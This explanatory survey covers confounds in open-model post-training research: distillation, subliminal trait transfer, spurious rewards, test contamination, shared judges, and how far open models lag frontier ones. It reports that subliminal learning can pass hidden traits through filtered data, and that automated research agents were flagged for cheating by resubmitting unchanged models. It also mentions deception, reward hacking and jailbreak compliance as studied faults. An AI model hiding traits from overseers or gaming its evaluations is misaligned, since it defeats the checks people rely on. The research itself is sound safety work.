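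Teacher models also pass on more of their training data than their users may realise. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with just the marker that opens a user's turn, which normally appears only in post-training. The model generated requests and answers, many of which closely matched examples from its post-training data. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic question that differed from the original mainly in its wrong options.

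Barbero's team then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of these extracted examples. On most of eight benchmarks, it scored about as well as a model trained on the original data, but it was worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%). A student trained on a teacher's outputs is therefore partly trained on the teacher's own post-training data, which may include safety examples. The experiment did not measure refusals, and the extraction method works directly only on open models, where the user controls the markers.

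Weaknesses may spread in the same way. Attacks that researchers developed against Vicuna also worked on ChatGPT, possibly because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

### Students that take their teacher's name

In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026), Ziqian Zhong fine-tuned models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions. The questions came from No Robots, a dataset with human-written answers, which served as the control. Zhong had various assistants answer the same questions and removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. Each student then answered 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, the results included:

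| Answers used for fine-tuning | Claimed to be GPT | Claimed to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Human-written | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 54.0% |

Zhong's explanation is that the base model had already seen a lot of text by and about assistants, so it could recognise Claude's way of writing and had learned that such a writer calls itself Claude. In support of this, newer base models generally showed stronger effects, and Pythia, the oldest family tested, showed none. Answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little effect on Olmo.

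Zhong also had another model rewrite Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of three students, while the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept a little under half of it. But the rewriting changed both the writer and the style, so a follow-up separated the two by asking GPT, Claude and Gemini models to imitate one another. Over 36 fine-tuning runs, the students' writing moved towards the imitated model's, but their claims to be that model changed by only 0.3 percentage points. They claimed to be from the actual writer's family about 18 points more often than students trained on human answers did. DeepSeek was again a partial exception. Imitation apparently leaves some trace of the writer, though the experiment did not identify it.

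A model can adopt its teacher's name without adopting its teacher's values. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen assistant claimed to be Claude 40% of the time, but it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about Taiwan, while Claude hedged every time. Zhong ran each setup only once, so small differences between models mean little.

### Subliminal learning

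In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and think about them all the time, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. It may then reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when someone asks for its favourite animal.

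Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen 2.5 7B. It usually failed when teacher and student had started from different models. A short calculation in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why. Write the teacher's parameters as

θ_T = θ_0 + ε · v

where θ_0 is the starting model, v is the direction in which the love of cats moved it, with length 1, and ε is the distance it moved. If the student also starts at θ_0 and training on numbers changes its parameters by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

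‖θ_0 + δ − θ_T‖² − ‖θ_0 − θ_T‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · v)

If δ · v is positive, a small enough step moves the student closer to the teacher. For example, with ε = 1, a step of length 0.1, and δ · v = 0.02, the squared distance changes by 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03.

To see why δ · v should be positive, let J be the matrix that records how each output on the number task responds to each parameter. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J · εv. Gradient descent on the squared difference then moves the student by δ = ηJᵀJ · εv, where η is the step size. This gives

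δ · v = ηε‖Jv‖²

which cannot be negative. The student learns to match the teacher's numbers by moving part of the way along the path that made the teacher love cats. A student that started elsewhere has a different J, and the same numbers may push it in a direction unrelated to cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the same point without the mathematics: the two models must share the internal structures that link a bias to a shift in the numbers.

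This argument shows why a shared start helps, but it does not rule out transfer by other routes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
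|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start therefore makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability. Tang's team also found that part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

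Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider it an artefact of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. With Qwen, the effect peaked at a medium number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one setting, a student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. However, Tang's team found the effect when training all of Pythia's parameters.

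Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that a single vector added to the student's activations carries the teacher's trait (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). Traits that one vector represents poorly did not transfer, so complicated goals may be harder to pass on this way than a favourite animal.

The risk is greatest for researchers who have one copy of a model write training data for another. A keyword filter or a read through the data would not reveal the trait, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a model judge may not detect it. A good control is to train a second student on the same kind of data written by an unaltered copy of the teacher. Choosing a student from another model family reduces the risk but does not remove it. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through ordinary prose, even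 after filtering.

### Recognising a teacher from its phrasing

When a dataset's origin is unclear, a student model's grammar can offer clues about its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five open models and tried to identify each copy's teacher. Comparing the wording of students and teachers was almost useless, as was measuring how predictable each student's text was under each teacher.

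Part-of-speech patterns worked better. The team replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. A simple classifier based on these patterns identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on sequences of actual words was usually somewhat less accurate.

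The test is too inaccurate to prove that a company copied a rival's model, and it works only if the true teacher is among the candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues also expect further fine-tuning or a mixture of teachers to obscure the signal. But the test shows that students keep their teachers' sentence patterns even when their wording differs from their teachers'. A judge biased toward those patterns could reward them without anyone noticing.

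### When one model writes, labels and judges

Some experiments use a single model to write the training answers, choose the better answer in each pair and judge the finished assistant. Any bias in that model then affects all three steps. Suppose the model favors answers with academic references, whether or not the references exist. It writes answers full of references and chooses the answer with more of them in each pair. The assistant learns to invent references, and the model's evaluation counts this as an improvement.

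Collecting more data would not reveal the error, because the labels and the final evaluation are wrong in the same direction. The reported improvement would also look consistent, because the student has learned to produce the kind of output the judge scores highly.

GPT-4 supplied both the preference labels used to train Zephyr and the judgments used to benchmark it. Any bias in GPT-4, such as a bias toward long answers, could therefore have shaped Zephyr's training and then raised its benchmark scores. Zephyr may still have been a real improvement, but GPT-4's judgments alone cannot show how much of one.

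### Random rewards that improved Qwen

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that the base model can mislead researchers even in RLVR, where a program checks the answers and no teacher is involved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, on a standard set of mathematics problems. They varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1 or 0, and tested the model on 500 problems from MATH, of which it had solved 49.4% before training.

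| An answer received a reward if | Gain on MATH |
|---|---|
| It was correct | +29.1 points |
| It matched the model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| It matched a label known to be wrong | +24.1 points |
| A virtual coin came up heads | +21.4 points |
| It contained a final answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 points |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The same training almost never helped models from other families. OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little from misleading rewards or got worse. The team also tried two published methods that use very little information about the right answers. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but rarely helped the others.

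Shao's team traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It solved 61% of problems when it wrote code and 28% when it did not. Training with misleading rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more.

If the model had used code in every answer and code had stayed equally accurate, it would have scored 61%, a gain of about 11 points. The habit therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the improvement. In an experiment that supports this, the researchers made the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama lacked this skill.

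It is still strange that a coin toss could teach anything. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With random rewards, good and bad answers both have an expected advantage of zero, so these changes should cancel out on average.

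The random pushes do not quite cancel because GRPO limits, or clips, how far one round of training can change each token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping blocks only downward pushes, below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping blocks pushes in both directions, above 0.012 and below 0.008. Over many random pushes, the model therefore drifts towards what it already tends to write, which for this model is Python. When Shao's team removed the clipping, the steady gains disappeared, and scores rose or fell by chance.

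### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation, which is that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH problem and asked them to continue:

| Test and model | Reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
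| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Newer test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The newer test came out after Qwen2.5, so Qwen could not have memorised it. Wu's team then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have leaked and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and the model quickly got worse when it was rewarded for wrong answers.

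This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the test problems, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole effect. Long calculations are a different kind of problem from those in MATH, as well as being new to Qwen, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, so the skill depended on familiar wording.

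Some of the gain may not reflect learning of either kind. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official conversation format than when it contained only the question. Part of the gain from training made up for this low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several papers, including Shao's. They argue that reinforcement learning should first beat a well-prompted base model, a baseline that is easy to test.

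Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that misleading rewards can help even without leaked questions. Its claim that its own training data was clean relies on the published list of Qwen's sources, which may be incomplete. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the model, but it assumes part of what it sets out to show by counting a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right after it.

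On both accounts, the ability came from pretraining and the reward only brought it out. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen would have reported a large success either way.

### Assistant text in base models

Base models also pick up habits from other assistants, because web pages now contain many conversations with chatbots. According to Zhong, Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. This explains why the Olmo 3 base model claimed to be a GPT model in a quarter of its answers before any further training, and why it did so more often after training on human answers. Those answers taught it to respond as an assistant, and it had learned more about ChatGPT than about any other assistant.

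Developers also add such text on purpose, which may be why Olmo 3's base model presented both sides of an issue even after Rosser and Lee trained it only on coding problems. Pythia is a useful comparison because its training text predates ChatGPT, but it is a much weaker model.

### Controls for each confound

Each of these confounds has a fairly simple control:

| Possible explanation of the result | Control | Sign that the explanation is right |
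|---|---|---|
| A quirk of the base model | Repeat the experiment on several base families | The gain appears in only one family |
| Any training at all would have helped | Assign labels or rewards at random | The gain survives |
| The student copied its teacher | Train on human-written answers instead | The gain disappears |
| The judge shares the teacher's tastes | Use a judge unrelated to the teacher, and check a sample with people | The gain shrinks |
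| The teacher passed on something invisible | Train without a teacher | The gain disappears |
| The base model had seen the test | Use questions written after its release | The gain appears only on old questions |

None of these controls is perfect. Base families are not fully independent, because their pretraining text overlaps. Human-written answers differ from a teacher's in length and quality, and some volunteers paste in chatbot answers, as happened in OpenAssistant. A new test cannot help if the training data includes it, as when UltraFeedback included TruthfulQA.

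Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter research agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching and reading. Ai2 trained it "without any distillation", using reinforcement learning in simulated search environments. Training without a teacher used to seem impractical for complicated tasks. The original DR Tulu began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B, according to rl-research's *DR Tulu SFT 8B*. DR Tulu 2 beat all other open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks and outscored the strongest of them by an average of 9.7 points.

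The simulation also made training much cheaper. Ai2 collected the web pages in advance and stored them locally, so it paid $17.52 in search fees instead of the $4,548 that live searches would have cost. Other researchers can use the same environment, change it, and measure the effect.

DR Tulu 2 shows that training without a teacher can produce a strong agent, but it does not remove every outside influence. The agent started from a pretrained model whose training data may have included text from AI assistants. DR-Anything, Ai2's software for building the environments, also generates the questions and grading criteria automatically, and a preference built into those criteria could shape the agent much as a teacher's answers would.

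### A flawed experiment and its repair

A hypothetical experiment tests whether a new set of preference pairs teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A researcher takes a Qwen base model, fine-tunes it on GPT-4o's conversations and then runs DPO on the new pairs, which GPT-4o wrote and labelled. GPT-4o also judges the result. Refusals rise from 10% to 85%, and the researcher attributes the 75-point gain to the pairs.

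To repair the experiment, the researcher switches to an unrelated judge, checks a sample of its verdicts with human raters, and trains several versions of three base models. The invented refusal rates are:

| Training | Qwen | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| SFT on GPT-4o's conversations | 72% | 65% | 70% |
| The same, then DPO with random labels | 73% | 64% | 71% |
| The same, then DPO with the real labels | 81% | 74% | 72% |
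| SFT on human-written conversations | 25% | 20% | 31% |
| The same, then DPO with the real labels | 36% | 30% | 33% |

The original Qwen model now scores 81% instead of 85%, so the choice of judge accounted for 4 points. SFT on GPT-4o's conversations alone raised refusals from 10% to 72%, which accounts for another 62 points. The real labels add 8 points over random ones on Qwen, 10 on Llama and 1 on Olmo. The pairs do seem to work on two of the three families, including when the earlier conversations came from people, but the effect is about a tenth of what the researcher first reported.

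The remaining influence is GPT-4o, which wrote the answers in the pairs. To remove it, the researcher could have each model write its own pairs and ask people to label them. The researcher also needs a set of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score 100% on this test.

The repaired version requires five trained models for each base, and training each one three times would help separate real effects from luck. With three bases, that makes 45 models. If each took as long as a typical Zephyr run, they would take 1,440 to 2,880 chip-hours in total, or about $2,900 to $5,800 at $2 an hour.

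## Do results from open models hold for frontier models?

Some results from small open models have also held for models several times larger, but there is little evidence on whether they hold for frontier models, the most capable of their time. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, but academics mostly retrain much smaller models, which are further behind and go through simpler post-training.

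### The gap in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a combined benchmark index and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores even earlier with private models.

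Other measures give similar or larger gaps. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI used its own index to put the average gap since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public test questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public questions because developers can train on them or tune their models to similar ones.

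Few academic groups can retrain the models in these comparisons. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 40 Nvidia H200 chips, and training needs several times more memory. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would take up a tenth of one chip's memory.

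Academic experiments mostly use models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when Meta released it in July 2024, so closed models had reached its level by May 2024, more than two and a half years before Raschka's comparison. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, on which Ai2 built Tülu 3, are weaker, so they lag by at least that much. Newer small models are closer to the frontier, but a researcher who uses Llama 3.1 8B because earlier papers did is studying a model several generations old.

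### From one pipeline to many specialists

In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) argued that complete frontier post-training is rapidly moving out of reach for lack of resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023. Lambert worked on Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo and now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for post-training research. He considers the problem solvable, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

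Part of the reason is that the recipes have become more complicated. InstructGPT went through a single sequence of stages, and so did Tülu 3. In 2025 DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage. In 2026 several developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

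1. The developer trains a separate teacher for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks, with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
2. A general student model writes its own answers to prompts from all these fields.
3. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher.

The quantity that training reduces at each token is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence,

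D = sum over tokens v of π_S(v) · log[ π_S(v) / π_T(v) ]

where π_S(v) and π_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v as the next token. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. Then D is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Unlike ordinary imitation, this method corrects text that the student wrote itself, and unlike RLVR, it gives feedback on every token.

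Lambert and Timbers suggest that developers adopted the method because a single reinforcement learning run on mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. Using specialist models also lets separate teams work in parallel. Xiaomi introduced the method in January 2026 with about six teacher models, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. Other 2026 models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were trained differently.

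Olmo 3 kept Tülu 3's simple post-training sequence. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert explains that the work was already straining Ai2's capacity to organise it, and says that the result does not represent what frontier laboratories do. Timbers adds that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes, with Olmo 3 as an exception. Much of the alignment research that traced faults to training data examined DPO on Olmo, so the published repairs would need new tests on models trained without DPO. The faults may still arise in those models if developers use similar preferences in another stage.

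### Where the computation goes

Post-training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. In an estimate included in Lambert's talk, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024, rising to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. These are shares of everything the two companies run rather than of one model's training, and the later figures are projections, but the shift toward post-training is clear.

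Reinforcement learning on long tasks is one reason. The model has to attempt each task many times, and an attempt can now involve hundreds of steps. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's median times from one day of a training run with a million attempts:

| Type of task | Median time per attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
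| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Using a model as a judge when a program cannot check the answer adds to the cost, and so does monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. An academic group can still afford the work in the first two rows of the table. The work in the last two rows is closer to what people now use frontier models for, and to situations where an unsupervised model could do damage.

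### AI agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of whether alignment methods carry over to larger models. In it, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

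Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. In every round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any outcome. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks and calculated for each

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

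A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the distance to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The program rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

The design rules out some confounds common in research on open models. The agents could not train on their own answers or those of any stronger model, so a student could not copy a safer teacher. They also never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each fault was hidden from them entirely. For every fault, the top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark.

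Chen and Wen's team also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents, unlike the researchers, could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which biases it upwards. The team therefore does not treat this as a direct comparison. They also compared 30 agent runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not, and found that the human idea gave no advantage.

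The team then applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The improvement on the hidden benchmarks persisted for all ten faults, and it mostly persisted in conversations with an automated auditor. Searching on a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalised, so the variety of tests seems to have been important. The original models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the largest of the bigger models had at most about 33 billion.

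For models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents ran new searches and again reduced the faults. They also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to write about 2,400 training examples, which raised the early version's score in the automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The examples do not account for the whole 65%, because the early version had already received some alignment training. The result is encouraging evidence that the search procedure works near the frontier, but it does not show that a method found on a 2-billion-parameter model would work there.

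All these faults could be measured with benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research have no such clear measure of success. They warn that AI agents doing this research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and that a developer could wrongly conclude that the next model was safe. Chen's team accepts this limitation and chose measurable faults partly because of it. Even with benchmarks, the team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

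### Results that change with size

The drop in refusals after DPO also held at several model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Other results reverse as models get larger. Anthropic's early prompt of invented conversations made small models worse at coding and large ones better, and SimPO did much worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but better at 7 billion.

Lambert suspects that the same is true of whole training recipes. He doubts that starting with large-scale reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did, is useful for models of Olmo's size (7 to about 30 billion parameters), though he thinks the approach has more potential. If he is right, a university group that tested it on the models it can afford might reject it even though it works very well on larger ones.

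### How Olmicro helps

Comparing a small model with a large one from another developer is a poor test of how size affects results, because the two also differ in data and training. Ai2's Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, is a suite of five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Researchers used Pythia for such same-recipe comparisons after 2023, but its largest model scores at about chance on MMLU. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest Olmicro model roughly matches SmolLM3 3B, an open base model trained on more than twice as much text.

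Suppose a method reduces sycophancy by 12 points at 275 million parameters, 9 at 810 million and 6 at 2.7 billion. A researcher who tested only the largest model would report a 6-point reduction. Testing all three would show that the effect shrinks by about 3 points each time the model triples in size, and might disappear at around 25 billion parameters.

Ai2 found that benchmark scores across the suite are fairly predictable. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. But a particular fault may not change as smoothly with size as average ability usually does. The largest model is only ten times the size of the smallest, and Kimi K3 is about a thousand times larger than the largest, so extending the trend that far would be a guess.

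The larger Olmicro models also trained on more text, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. A difference between them could therefore come from the amount of text rather than the number of parameters. To help control for this, a researcher can use the 1,707 intermediate checkpoints to compare a large model early in training with a smaller one that has trained on about as much text.

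Training the smallest model takes about a day on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 192 chip-hours. The largest takes about a week on 128 chips, or 21,500 chip-hours. Many groups could therefore repeat the smallest run with different pretraining data, which they can't do with Olmo 3.

### Who supplies fully open models?

Most open releases still lack the data needed for such work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The exceptions come from a few groups, and Ai2 has been the most important of them for post-training research.

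Ai2 lost much of the team behind Olmo in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March to work on larger models. GeekWire quoted the board's chair, Bill Hilf, as saying it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." According to GeekWire, at least ten former staff had joined Microsoft by May, including Olmo co-lead Hanna Hajishirzi and the core of the project's team. Lambert and Timbers also left.

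Funding may have contributed. People familiar with Ai2's finances told GeekWire that the main funder was replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical applications over open base models. The funder said Ai2's mission was unchanged and its own plans were still under development. Ai2 also has a share in a five-year, $152 million project, funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for science.

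Ai2 has kept releasing models and tools since then. In October it published *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (2026), which describes software for training models with up to trillions of parameters. Ai2 calls this software one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. Olmicro and DR Tulu 2 followed within two days of each other. They show that Ai2 remains committed to openness, but both are far smaller than Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters. The next Olmo will be a better test of whether Ai2 can still train a large general assistant.

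Marin may provide a larger fully open model first. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Anyone could follow the run as it happened, and the team published a prediction of the result in advance. Pretraining was due to end on 1 December.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses Nvidia's Nemotron models as its main example of a release between open-weight and fully open, because Nvidia publishes a good amount of the training data but not all of it. Researchers can study much of how a Nemotron model learned, but they cannot rule out that a behaviour came from the unpublished data.

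These sources are less independent than they look, because several have ties to Nvidia. The company makes Nemotron and helps fund Ai2's science project, and the foundation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing power for Marin's run. Nvidia sells chips, so it has good reason to want many people training models, and its interests currently match those of academic researchers. If its priorities changed, several suppliers could be in difficulty at once. Researchers would still have the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind frontier models each year.

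### When is a small model enough?

A result from one small model can disprove a general claim, regardless of what experiments on larger models find. Training with random rewards raised the scores of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a higher score after reinforcement learning does not prove that the reward was informative.

Small models also suit questions about mechanisms, including those in the newest training recipes. In small models, subliminal learning was strongest when the teacher and student shared a starting point. Specialist teachers and the student they train share one when they all come from the same SFT model, so an unwanted trait in the coding teacher might pass to the student through harmless-looking code. A university group could plant a trait in one of three small specialists, merge them into one student and test it for the trait. The experiment would not give the rate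 of transfer in a frontier model, but developers would learn from it whether to check.

Researchers can also run more experiments on small models because each run costs less. Chen's training runs took half an hour each, so the agents could try about 150 methods for each fault and repeat promising ones. With only one run on a large model, a researcher cannot tell a real effect from luck. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert sees many neglected questions in open post-training research, including character training, which shapes a model's personality, and ways to control how long a model reasons. Research on these two topics may not need a trillion-parameter model.

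Small models provide the weakest evidence about faults they are not capable of. If a 2-billion-parameter model cannot complete a day-long software project, researchers cannot use it to study how a model behaves in the sixth hour of one, when it has forgotten an instruction or found a way around a restriction. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults are too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a benchmark, yet could become dangerous in stronger successors. They did not test whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now the largest part of frontier training.

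A problem found in a small model is therefore a good reason to look for it in a large one, but failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that the large model lacks it. One affordable approach is to develop a method on small models and save part of the budget to test it at 32 or 70 billion parameters. This would reveal an effect that fades with size, but not a fault that appears only in long agent tasks. To study such faults, outside researchers would need access to a frontier model and its training.
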